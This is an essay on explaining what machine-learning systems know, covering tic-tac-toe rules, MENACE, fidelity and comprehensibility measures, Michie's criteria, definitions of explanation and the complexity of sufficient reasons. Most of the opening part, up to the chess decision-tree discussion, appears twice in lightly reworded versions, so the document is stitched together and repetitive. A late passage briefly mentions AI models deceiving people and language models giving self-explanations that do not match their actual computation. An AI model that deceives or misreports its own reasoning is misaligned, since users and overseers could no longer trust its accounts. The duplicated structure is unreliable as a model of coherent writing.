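# Explaining machine knowledge: how what a computer has learned can be passed to people and to other machines

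## Two forms of machine knowledge and how to tell that it has been passed on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by working through examples. The program commonly stores what it learns in one of two forms. Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit statements, such as if-then rules, which a person or another program can read and reason with individually. Numeric knowledge consists of the trained numbers, or weights, in a model such as a neural network, where no single weight represents a fact.

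The form of the knowledge matters when a person or another machine needs it. A doctor may want to learn what a diagnostic model has learned from thousands of scans, or an engineer may want a small, cheap model to do the work of a large one. Knowledge transfer means that the recipient, human or machine, becomes able to do on new cases what the holder of the knowledge can do. An explanation is anything the holder, or someone acting for it, produces to help the recipient understand and use the knowledge, though definitions of the term differ.

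### One winning move, held in two ways

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show both forms. Number the cells 1 to 9 by rows. X has marks on 1 and 5, O has marks on 2 and 9, and X moves next:

```
X  O  3
4  X  6
7  8  O
```

X cannot win at once, because O's mark on 9 blocks the diagonal. But there is a rule that finds a win one turn later. Two marks of one player make an open pair if they lie in a line whose third cell is empty. The rule is to move so that X has two open pairs and O has none. Try cell 7. The marks on 1 and 7 now threaten cell 4, and the marks on 5 and 7 threaten cell 3. O's two marks share no line, so O has no win of its own to play, and it can fill only one of the two threatened cells. X takes the other. (Cell 4 passes the test as well, since it threatens 6 and 7. Cells 3, 6 and 8 give X at most one open pair.)

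A learning program has found this rule. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave their system the legal moves, a test for a won game and a way to count pairs. It returned a logic program, a set of if-then rules in formal logic that a computer can run and a trained person can read. One of those rules is the one above: a move from board A to board B wins at depth two if B has exactly two pairs for X and none for O.

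"Play 7" follows only when somebody applies the rule to the board, because the rule mentions no particular cell. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, calls the rule and the board explicit knowledge, and what can be inferred from them implicit knowledge. One advantage of this approach, which Belle traces to the computer scientist John McCarthy, is that outsiders can inspect the statements and improve the system by adding new ones.

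A small neural network can play the same game. Each cell becomes a number, 1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for empty, so the board above becomes the list 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1. These nine numbers go to 20 intermediate units. Each unit multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Nine output units, one per cell, then each calculate a score by multiplying the 20 results by another set of weights and adding the products. The program plays the empty cell with the highest score. The network has 9 × 20 + 20 × 9 = 360 weights. They start random, and training gradually adjusts them over many games to favour moves that led to wins.

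Suppose cell 7 gets the highest score. The network has found the winning move, yet none of its 360 weights means "pair". Each weight affects the scores of many moves on many boards. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) describes the usual argument that what one part of a network holds typically depends on many other parts, perhaps all of them, so a change to one part has effects throughout the network. Anyone can print the weights and follow the arithmetic, but as Belle points out, a description at that level is too opaque for people to decipher.

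A network that always plays as the pair rule prescribes does not necessarily have the rule inside it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues show that inferring the rule from the network's behavior requires a further premise, that the network would fail without the rule, and researchers rarely have evidence for that. They tested T5, a language model from 2020, on four tasks, one of which was detecting palindromes. In one setting, the training data used one vocabulary for palindromes and another for everything else, and the test swapped the two. A model that had learned what a palindrome is should do just as well after the swap. On all four tasks, T5 did significantly worse after a swap than it did on new vocabulary. The result does not prove that networks cannot learn rules, since the vocabulary alone gave away the answer in training, but it shows how a model can succeed at a task that a rule describes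 while relying on something else.

MENACE, a learning machine made of matchboxes, is a real and much older example of numeric knowledge of noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can meet. Each box held coloured beads, one colour per possible move. The operator shook the box for the current position and played the move whose colour rolled out first. After a defeat, the operator removed the chosen beads. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each box used in the game, and after a win, three.

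The box for the board above would have started with ten beads, two for each empty cell. One win after playing cell 7 would raise the chance of that move from 2 in 10 to 5 in 13. A bead count is easier to interpret than a network's weight because it belongs to one move in one position. But no box contains the idea of a pair, and what MENACE learned in one box did not affect how it played from any other.

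### Copying, translating and teaching

The simplest way to pass on this knowledge is to copy it, but that works only between machines of the same design. If an engineer loads the 360 weights into a second network with the same layout, that network will play exactly as the original does, mistakes included. The weights would not fit a network with 30 intermediate units, and a person has no way to load them.

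Translation puts the knowledge into another form. A researcher might study the network's moves and write rules that reproduce them, or build a network from rules. The recipient no longer needs the original design, but some of the knowledge may be lost, and the translation can be as hard to read as the original.

In teaching, the recipient builds its own version of the knowledge from examples, explanations or both, and then has to generalise. If the board above is turned a quarter-turn clockwise, X has 3 and 5 and O has 6 and 7. A pupil who memorised "play 7" cannot make that move, because O is already there. One who understood the pair rule can play cell 1, which threatens to win at both 2 and 9. Tests of teaching therefore need new cases, because memory and understanding give the same score on the old ones. The pupil may also be a machine, as in distillation, where one model (the student)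 learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

Experts can teach a skill without stating its rules. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) described how engineers built expert systems, programs meant to give advice as a specialist would, by asking specialists for their rules. The specialists were confident that they could state them, but Michie and Hayes-Michie thought this confidence mostly ill founded, and more so the more complex the skill. They observed that experts teach apprentices mostly through a careful sequence of graded examples. If that is right, examples alone can pass on a good deal, and an explanation has to be judged by what it adds to them.

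### Fidelity and comprehensibility

Fidelity is one of two separate measures of a translation's success. It is how often a copy or simplified version of a model gives the same output as the original. If a set of rules picks the network's move on 950 boards out of 1,000, its fidelity on those boards is 0.95. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not correctness, so a perfectly faithful version of a bad player also plays badly. The figure also depends on which boards the researcher chose.

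Comprehensibility is how accurately people classify new cases after briefly studying a rule or program that they can no longer see. It is tested much as reading is tested at school, where a pupil reads a passage and then answers questions about what it states and implies. The result depends on the readers as well as the text. Students who know formal logic may do well with a program that other people can't understand.

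An explanation can have high fidelity without being comprehensible, and the reverse is also possible. A printout of all 360 weights has a fidelity of 1, but a reader who has put it away does no better than guessing. Anyone can apply the rule "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a corner" after ten seconds, but on the board above it treats cells 3 and 7 alike, although only one of them wins by the pair rule.

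An invented example shows how a rule's faithfulness to the network combines with readers' accuracy in applying it. Suppose a simple rule predicts the network's answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a board is won, and is right 60% of the time. Readers apply the rule correctly 95% of the time, and their slips are equally likely on every board. They match the network in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of cases by applying the rule correctly when it is right, and in another 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% because a slip cancels the rule's error, for a total of 59%. Readers would match the network equally often with a perfectly faithful rule that they applied correctly 59% of the time.

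Real cases from chess support this. Michie's 1995 paper *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* reports on programs that learned to recognise illegal positions of two kings and a rook. Decision trees, or branching series of questions, classified about 98% of new positions correctly once researchers had given them helpful attributes to ask about, but each tree was bulky and opaque, with 40 to 50 nodes. A program that learned logical rules produced short, clear but incomplete theories, and the best of its five reached 91%. These percentages measure agreement with the laws of chess, which here take the place of an original model. The verdict on clarity was Michie's own and was not tested on readers, though my guess is that readers would agree with him about the trees.

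## Two forms of machine knowledge and how to tell that it has been passed on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by working through examples. Programs commonly store what they learn in one of two forms. Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit statements, such as if-then rules, which a person or another program can read and reason with one by one. Numeric knowledge consists of the trained numbers, or weights, inside a model such as a neural network, none of which can be read as a fact on its own.

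The form of the knowledge matters once someone other than the program needs it. A doctor may want to learn what a diagnostic model has picked up from thousands of scans, or an engineer may want a small, cheap model to do the work of a large one. Knowledge transfer means that the recipient, human or machine, becomes able to do on new cases what the holder of the knowledge can do. An explanation is whatever the holder, or someone on its behalf, produces to help the recipient understand and use the knowledge, though others define the term differently.

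### One winning move in two forms

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show both forms. Number the cells 1 to 9 by rows. X has marks on 1 and 5, O has marks on 2 and 9, and X moves next:

```
X  O  3
4  X  6
7  8  O
```

X cannot win at once, because O's mark on 9 blocks the diagonal. But there is a rule that finds a win one turn later. Two marks of one player make an open pair if they lie in a line whose third cell is empty. The rule is to move so that X has two open pairs and O has none. Try cell 7. The marks on 1 and 7 now threaten cell 4, and the marks on 5 and 7 threaten cell 3. O's two marks share no line, so O has no win of its own to play, and it can fill only one of the two threatened cells. X takes the other. (Cell 4 passes the test as well, since it threatens 6 and 7. Cells 3, 6 and 8 give X at most one open pair.)

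A learning program has found this rule. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) gave their system the legal moves, a test for a won game and a way to count pairs. The system produced a logic program, a set of if-then rules in formal logic that a computer can run and a trained person can read. In this program, the rule is that a move from board A to board B wins at depth two if B has exactly two pairs for X and none for O.

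The rule mentions no particular cell, so "Play 7" follows only once somebody applies the rule to the board. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, calls knowledge explicit if the system has it in stated form, like the rule and the board, and implicit if it follows from those statements by reasoning. Outsiders can inspect the statements and improve the system by adding new ones, an advantage that Belle traces to the computer scientist John McCarthy.

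Suppose a small neural network plays the same game. Each cell becomes a number, 1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for empty, so the board above becomes the list 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1. These nine numbers go to 20 intermediate units. Each unit multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Nine output units, one per cell, then weight and add the 20 results to give each cell a score, and the program plays the empty cell with the highest score. The network has 9 × 20 + 20 × 9 = 360 weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them slightly over many games to favour moves that led to wins.

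If cell 7 gets the highest score, the network has found the winning move, but none of its 360 weights means "pair". Each weight affects the scores of many moves on many boards. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) describes the usual argument about such entanglement, which is that what one part of a network holds typically depends on many other parts, perhaps all of them, so a change in one place has effects everywhere. Anyone can print the weights and follow the arithmetic, but as Belle points out, a description at that level is too opaque for people to decipher.

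A network may always play as the pair rule prescribes without having the rule inside it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues show that researchers can infer the rule from the play only if they also assume that the network would fail without it, and that they have lacked evidence for this assumption. They trained T5, a language model from 2020, on four tasks, including detecting palindromes. In one setting, the palindromes in the training data used one vocabulary and everything else used another, and the test swapped the two. The swap should not affect a model that has learned what a palindrome is. Across all four tasks, T5 did significantly worse after a swap than on vocabulary that was merely new. Because the vocabulary alone could reveal the answer in training, this does not prove that networks cannot learn rules, but it does show that a model can succeed at a task that a rule describes while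 relying on something else.

MENACE, a learning machine made of matchboxes, is a real and much older example of numeric knowledge of noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). He used 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can meet. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator shook the box for the current position and played the move whose colour rolled out first. After a defeat, the operator removed the chosen beads. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the chosen colour to each box used in the game, and after a win, three.

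The box for the board above would have started with ten beads, two for each empty cell. One win after playing cell 7 would raise the chance of that move from 2 in 10 to 5 in 13. A bead count is easier to interpret than a network's weight because it belongs to one move in one position. Still, no box represents the idea of a pair, and the beads in one box don't affect the moves chosen from any other.

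### Copying, translating and teaching

The simplest way to pass on this knowledge is to copy it. If an engineer loads the 360 weights into a second network with the same layout, that network will play exactly as the original does, including its mistakes. But copying works only between machines of the same design, because a person or a network with a different layout, such as one with 30 intermediate units, has no matching place to put the weights.

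Translation puts the knowledge into another form. A researcher might study the network's moves and write down rules that reproduce them, or build a network out of rules. The recipient no longer needs the original design, but some of the knowledge may be lost, and the translation can be as hard to read as the original.

In teaching, the recipient builds its own version of the knowledge from examples, explanations or both, and then has to generalise. After a quarter-turn clockwise, the board above has X in cells 3 and 5 and O in 6 and 7. A pupil who memorised "play 7" can't make that move because O holds the cell, but one who understood the pair rule can play cell 1, which threatens 2 and 9. Tests of teaching therefore need new cases, because memory and understanding give the same score on the old ones. The pupil may also be a machine, as in distillation, where one model (the student) learns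 to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

Teaching does not require stated rules. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) discussed the engineers who built expert systems, programs meant to give advice as a specialist would, by asking specialists for their rules. The specialists were confident that they could state them, but Michie and Hayes-Michie thought this confidence was mostly ill founded, and more so for more complex skills. They observed that an expert with an apprentice teaches mostly through a careful sequence of graded examples. If that is right, examples alone can pass on a good deal, and an explanation should be judged by what it adds to them.

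### Fidelity and comprehensibility

A translation can succeed or fail in two respects. One is fidelity, which is how often a copy or simplified version of a model gives the same output as the original. If a set of rules picks the same move as the network on 950 boards out of 1,000, its fidelity on those boards is 0.95. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not correctness, so a perfectly faithful version of a bad player also plays badly. The figure also depends on which boards the researcher chose.

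Comprehensibility is how accurately people classify new cases after briefly studying a rule or program, without seeing it again. The measure is similar to a school reading test, in which pupils read a passage and then answer questions about what it states and what follows from it. The result depends on the group of readers as well as the text. For example, students who know formal logic may do well with a program that other people can't understand.

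High fidelity and comprehensibility do not guarantee each other. A printout of all 360 weights has a fidelity of 1, but a reader who has put it away will do no better than guessing. Anyone can apply the rule "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a corner" after ten seconds, but on the board above it treats cells 3 and 7 alike, while the network plays only one of them.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a rule's faithfulness to the network combines with readers' accuracy in applying it. The example uses a yes-or-no question, such as whether the network classifies a board as won. If a simple rule agrees with the network 60% of the time, and readers apply the rule correctly 95% of the time, with slips equally likely on every board, they match the network in 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 of cases by using the rule properly. They match it in another 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 of cases because a slip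 cancels the rule's error, for a total of 59%. They would match the network equally often with a perfectly faithful rule that they applied correctly 59% of the time.

Real cases from chess support the same conclusion. Michie's 1995 paper *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes programs that learned to recognise illegal positions of two kings and a rook. Decision trees, which are branching series of questions, classified about 98% of new positions correctly once researchers had given them helpful attributes to use, but each tree was bulky and opaque, with 40 to 50 nodes. A program that learned logical rules produced five theories that were short and clear but incomplete, and the best of them reached 91%. These percentages measure agreement with the laws of chess, which here take the place of an original model. Michie judged the clarity himself and did not test it on readers.

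Decision trees are symbolic, since anyone can read each question in them, but symbolic form doesn't guarantee that people will understand the whole. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also deny that being readable is either necessary or sufficient for being symbolic. Size is one obstacle to understanding. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, recalled a program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for the endgame, so he had the machine work out the best move in every position and store the results in a table of four million entries. Although each entry is explicit, nobody could learn the endgame by reading the table.

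How the knowledge is organised also matters. Michie described a single decision tree of 83 nodes for a different endgame, king and pawn against king and rook, and called it "useless" as a theory for humans. The researcher Alen Shapiro then worked from the same 36 basic attributes with a chess master, who named eight intermediate ideas. A program learned a small tree for each idea. The resulting top-level rule has just five conditions, including whether White can safely capture the rook.

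### Michie's criteria and the explanatory effect

Michie had wanted machine learning to produce something people could use for a long time. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, a sequel to the matchbox paper, already listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim besides accuracy. In 1988 he turned the aim into three criteria, each of which includes the one before:

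- Weak: the program predicts better as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied the data alone.

MENACE improved with play, so it meets the weak criterion, but it fails the strong one because its beads don't express what it learned as an explicit rule. A program that prints the pair rule meets the strong criterion. We can't tell from the printout whether it also meets the ultra-strong criterion, because that depends on how the rule affects the people who read it. Michie's reasons for these criteria were partly practical. In their report of the same year, Michie and Hayes-Michie asked for rules that both computers and people can interpret, and they considered it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control without such rules.

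The ultra-strong criterion calls for a comparison, and Ai and colleagues wrote it as a subtraction, which in simpler notation reads:

explanatory effect = S_explained − S_examples

Both terms are average scores on new cases of the concept being taught, such as "a move that wins in two turns". S_examples is the score of people who studied only a set of examples, and S_explained is the score of people who studied an explanation based on what the machine learned from those examples. As a hypothetical example, if S_explained is 0.65 and S_examples is 0.40, the effect is a gain of 0.25. If S_explained is instead 0.30, the effect is −0.10, which means the explanation was harmful.

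The definition should include the negative case because an explanation may leave a learner worse off. For example, a learner who half remembers a long rule may do worse than one who only looked at the examples.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the two scores come from separate groups drawn at random from one population. It treats a positive effect as necessary for ultra-strong learning and also calls for statistical tests, because a difference in scores can arise by chance. If individual scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each group has 20 people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06. The gain of 0.25 is about four times that, so chance would rarely produce it. The harm of 0.10 is only about one and a half times the standard error, so it could be due to chance.

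A positive effect can also fall well short of complete transfer. People who score 0.65 still get 35% of the new boards wrong, even if the machine gets every one right. An effect of zero could mean that the explanation was bad or that the examples were so easy that nobody needed it.

The subtraction works with any form of explanation. Researchers have so far used it with logic programs, text and images, and Ai and colleagues leave both the format and the kind of score open. This makes the measure broader than Michie's criteria. A neural network whose knowledge is never expressed in symbols fails his strong criterion, and therefore the ultra-strong one too, but its explanatory effect is still positive if pictures drawn from it help people do better on new cases.

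## What counts as an explanation of rules and of a trained network

The explanatory effect measures how much an explanation helps people, but it doesn't define an explanation. Researchers disagree about the definition, so they require different things of a set of rules and a trained network. An invented bank's loan policy makes their accounts easier to compare. The bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and has never defaulted, or has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant can't. A rule base can represent this policy as two if-then rules. The simplest network, a single unit, can represent it as three weights: one point for a high income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor, with approval at two points or more.

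### The steps from facts to conclusion

On one account, an explanation is a derivation, the chain of steps that leads from the facts to the conclusion. The philosopher Carl Hempel similarly held that explaining an event in science means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A rule-based system can provide such an explanation by recording the rules it used. For example, a bank's system can explain why it approved Dana by showing that Dana has a guarantor and that the bank approves anyone with a guarantor.

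In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) defend a current version of this view. In their demonstration, a simulated drone and a ground vehicle search an apartment for keys that a man named Danny has lost. Panels on the screen show how the vehicle interpreted his request, which tasks it has planned and how it reasoned. One panel shows that a search for a lost object has preconditions, including knowing what the object looks like and where someone last saw it. The vehicle lacks both facts, which explains why it asks Danny two questions before it moves.

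Nirenburg and colleagues hold that systems built by machine learning can't give explanations of this kind. They accuse research on explainable AI of redefining "explanation" to include rationales that another program produces afterwards, which may have nothing to do with the actual reasons. They therefore use learned components only where they think nobody needs an explanation, such as in controlling a robot's movements.

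The definition does not exclude networks as neatly as Nirenburg and colleagues suggest, because a network's arithmetic is also a chain of steps from input to output. Dana, who has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which is more than 2. Anyone can follow that derivation. People cannot follow one with 360 weights, but explicit statements can also be too many to follow, as in Thompson's chess table. Nirenburg and colleagues need a derivation in familiar terms with few enough steps to follow.

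Their panels contain more than the derivation. The vehicle reasons in a formal language, and the program translates the record into English for the people watching. When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone that they are north of the couch and tells Danny that they are behind the couch.

### A change of signs

*Not just for humans* (Omicini, 2020) treats this kind of translation as the explanation itself. The idea comes from the theory of mathematics teaching, which distinguishes understanding a concept from using the signs for it. Pupils can work with a straight line only through signs, such as a sentence, a drawing or an equation. A conversion changes the kind of sign, as in moving from the drawing to the equation, and a treatment changes a sign within one kind, as in rewriting the equation. Teachers explain by doing both, and Omicini proposes calling any such transformation an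 explanation.

A treatment of the bank's policy would restate it as "refuse anyone who has no guarantor and either has a low income or has defaulted", which is logically equivalent. A conversion would draw it as a tree of questions. People can already read a rule base, so a treatment may be enough. A network needs a conversion from weights into rules, pictures or sentences.

On this account, an explanation is only what the explainer does, and it neither requires nor ensures understanding. Omicini points to textbooks, which explain things to readers the writer has never met. The definition may seem too broad, since Omicini would have to count even a perfect translation into a language that nobody in the room can read. But it helps researchers measure results, because they can count the explanations that fail or do harm. If an explanation had to produce understanding by definition, a harmful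 explanation would be a contradiction in terms.

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, a paper that Omicini co-wrote, put a similar idea into formal terms. To explain a model M is to produce another model M′. The explanation is admissible if the performance of M′ on the chosen inputs differs from that of M by less than a set tolerance, which is a requirement of fidelity. It is clear to a recipient A if

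I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε

where R and R′ are representations of the two models, I_A is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily A can interpret them, and ε is a margin chosen in advance. Fidelity doesn't depend on who is looking, while clarity, like comprehensibility, does.

Ciatto and colleagues admit that nobody can observe I_A directly, and say they only need to rank representations, such as a tree ahead of a network. But the inequality includes a margin, ε, and a ranking alone can't show whether A has gained more than that. A test of comprehensibility could measure the gain. Their definition is also narrower than the one in Omicini's own paper, which comes from mathematics teaching. For Ciatto and colleagues, a decision tree extracted from a network explains it, while a plot of the network's decisions only makes the same model easier to interpret. Under Omicini's definition, both would be explanations.

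Since that definition does not mention a human recipient, Omicini can also apply it to explanations between machines. Omicini's example is a legal system of several software agents, programs that act with some independence. Some are neural networks trained on legal databases, and others reason from a logical statement of the law. They exchange messages in a shared language and arguments through further protocols. But they are supposed to agree on a proposal before they present it to the people who decide, and Omicini argues that to do so, each agent needs access to how the others reached their results. The agents can't inspect one another's internal workings. In an open system, nobody can assume that every agent is sincere, and ratings of trust and reputation work badly as the system grows. Omicini therefore proposes building into each agent a module that describes its reasoning in symbols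 and can restate it in several forms.

This is a proposal, with no implementation or test. Machines can also learn from each other without symbols, as in distillation. The argument is stronger for a logic-based agent, which can't use another agent's result as a premise until somebody has expressed it as a statement. The point about sincerity also applies to explanations, because an agent that sends false answers can send false explanations too. But another agent can at least check a general statement. If a network's module outputs the statement that every applicant with a guarantor gets a loan, the other agent can submit applications and look for an exception.

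### A conversation with the user

A derivation stops at its premises, but people often want to know the reasons for those premises. Chaput, Cordier and Mille (2021), in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?*, imagine a bank's program that tells a customer it would have approved her loan if her salary were 1500 instead of 1200. She may well want to know why the threshold is 1500. In the system they would like to see, she could test her own interpretation by asking whether she is simply too poor for a loan. The system would correct her by explaining that far more loans of this sort had gone partly unpaid than had been repaid in full, so the risk was too high under the bank's regulations.

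Chaput and colleagues conclude that explanation is a process that the user helps to build, in the context of her own task and responsibilities. They say that few researchers have taken this idea seriously, and cite Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation as an exception. A record of a rule base's reasoning is therefore not enough. Early expert systems had such records, but their users could not add what they knew. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs is also not enough, because the user can't get further details from the tree. Chaput and colleagues find the What-If Tool for the machine-learning library TensorFlow more promising, because it lets people change an input and watch the effect. However, they doubt that it would help ordinary users, since it displays raw variables.

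The bank could add a rule that sets the threshold from past repayments, and the answer about 1500 would then be another derivation. This works for the question that Chaput and colleagues chose, but programmers would have to guess which premises customers will question, whereas in a conversation the customer says which ones.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, extend the idea to large language models, which can hold the conversation themselves. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offers help without being asked, and over many turns helps the user form a better picture of the model. Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess system works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It then uses puzzles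 made for that player to introduce a concept that no human player has. The player can ask questions throughout.

They propose testing the result by prediction. They treat a concept as a function that gives each case a value, such as whether the model would refuse a particular request. After the conversation, the user predicts the value for new cases, and a researcher compares these predictions with the model's values. If the true values are unavailable, the researcher can measure success at a task instead, for example by checking whether the chess player's rating goes up.

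The approach depends on a cooperative model. In June 2025, Kim and colleagues judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted researchers to take advantage of this while it lasted. They concede that a conversation can miss important behaviour, and they think inspecting a model's workings directly is better suited to high-stakes safety. Even a cooperative model may lack the knowledge the user wants because, they say, models do not know why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that fluent reasons need not reflect the computation that produced an answer, so a language model's account of itself must be tested separately for truth.

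Another objection in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* is that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation. Users who ask different questions get different explanations, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues discuss the same problem and suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which people can share and criticise. They also suggest using language models in place of users in early trials to save money. For testing, a simpler reply is that the explanatory effect compares average scores, so it can show whether the conversations helped, however much they varied, although it can't show which remark made the difference.

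### Understanding without explanation

People may also come to understand a system without an explanation in the strict sense, which requires both the explanation and the thing it explains to be true. The philosophers Salmon, Strevens and Khalifa tie scientific understanding closely to explanation. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that this link does not hold for opaque models. He thinks that nobody has access to the true causes of a deep network's particular decisions, and that people who insist on strict explanation will therefore never understand such networks.

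The claim about access is too strong. Páez mentions the randomness that engineers introduce when they select data and train and evaluate a model, but this randomness does not prevent anyone from following how the finished weights turn an input into an output. People lack a true account that is short enough to use. The practical conclusion still holds, because a true account that nobody can take in doesn't help anyone understand.

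Páez offers several other routes to understanding. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he says a mechanical model of the planets can make someone understand why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, even if she can't put the reason into words. People learn how a machine works by adjusting a lever and watching what changes. An underground map is easier for passengers to use because it distorts distances and the positions of tunnels. For an opaque model, the nearest equivalent is a proxy, a simpler model that approximates the original's behaviour. Páez judges models by a standard from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who asks whether a model is "true enough" for its purpose.

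Whether a proxy is true enough depends on its purpose. Suppose 4 applicants in 100 have a guarantor, and a proxy for the bank's policy ignores guarantors and approves anyone with a high income and no default. The proxy agrees with the bank on all 96 applicants without a guarantor, so its fidelity is at least 0.96. That is probably true enough for a manager forecasting how many loans the bank will make. But the proxy would mislead a low-income applicant, who might give up when all she needed was a guarantor. Páez accepts that a proxy can mislead, and requires it to be faithful, be comprehensible to its intended users, and have its limits stated openly.

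Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened requires a true account of it. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, and who therefore doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newton's physics, which is strictly false, and who may still understand the collapse. Both can be right, because Newton's errors are far too small to matter for a bridge, while the man is wrong about the thing he wants to know. By the same test, the proxy is an acceptable explanation for the manager but not for the applicant.

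Omicini could call a proxy or an underground map an explanation. Páez refuses, because he thinks the word loses its meaning if it covers anything that helps. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, because researchers would have to test the proxy the same way under either name. The dispute about the test is more substantial. Kim and colleagues accept successful prediction as evidence of understanding, whereas Páez wants people to be able to work out what would happen if things were different, and doubts they can learn this from watching how outputs vary with inputs. A pattern found that way may hold only for similar data. Prediction tests can address much of this worry if the new cases differ from the old ones in ways that would expose a shortcut, as the swapped vocabularies did in the palindrome experiment with T5.

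Some skills may be impossible to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. Kim and colleagues give the example of native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach anyone the rules behind them. If an explanation is a derivation, such knowledge has no explanation. Nirenburg and colleagues accept this for physical skills and consider it pointless to ask a robot exactly how it keeps its balance.

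But other people may be able to describe a skill that the person who has it can't. Linguists, for example, have written down many rules that native speakers follow but can't state. A network also differs from the person Polanyi describes because its weights are a complete record of what it has learned. For some networks, though, there may be no accurate description of that knowledge that is short enough for people to use. Omicini observes that people who want to share an intuition often make up a rational account of it. Such an account can help a learner even if it is wrong about how the person decided, so its truth and its usefulness need separate tests.

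### Sufficient reasons, and the cost of finding them

One kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, has an exact definition in logic, and mathematicians can prove how hard it is to compute. For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features, a sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the case's features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the values of the other features. In symbols, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if f(y) = f(x) for every case y that agrees with x on S. The reason is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient.

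Dana has a high income, no default and a guarantor. The guarantor is a sufficient reason for her loan, because the bank would approve her even with a low income and a past default. Her high income and clean record together are another, because the bank would approve her without the guarantor. Neither of those two features is enough alone. High income plus guarantor is sufficient but not minimal, since the income adds nothing. Dana therefore has exactly two minimal reasons:

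- she has a guarantor
- she has a high income and has never defaulted

A minimal reason can differ from a derivation. Suppose the bank uses a decision tree that checks an applicant's income first and then whether they have a guarantor. Dana has a high income and a guarantor, and she gets the loan. The derivation includes her income, but a minimal reason does not, because with a guarantor she would have got the loan whatever her income.

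A simple procedure finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the features, tries removing each one in turn, and puts a feature back if the rest no longer guarantee the decision. The bank ends up with Dana's income and clean record if it tries removing her guarantor first, but with the guarantor if it tries removing her income first. With 40 features, the procedure takes 40 checks, so its running time depends on how hard each check is.

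A proposed reason is easy to check in a linear model, which adds up weighted features as the bank's points do. We give every feature outside the reason its least favourable value and see whether the total still reaches the threshold. With only the guarantor fixed, Dana's total is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, which is just enough. In a decision tree, we follow every branch compatible with the fixed features and see whether they all end in the same decision. There is generally no such shortcut for a network with intermediate units, because the least favourable value of one feature can depend on the values of others. If a form has 40 yes-or-no questions and the proposed reason fixes 10 of them, the other 30 can be filled in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion.

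*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves how the difficulty of such questions compares across the three kinds of model. "Polynomial" in the table means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. The other entries name classes of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts believe none exists.

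| Question about a model's decisions | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features form a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k features reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

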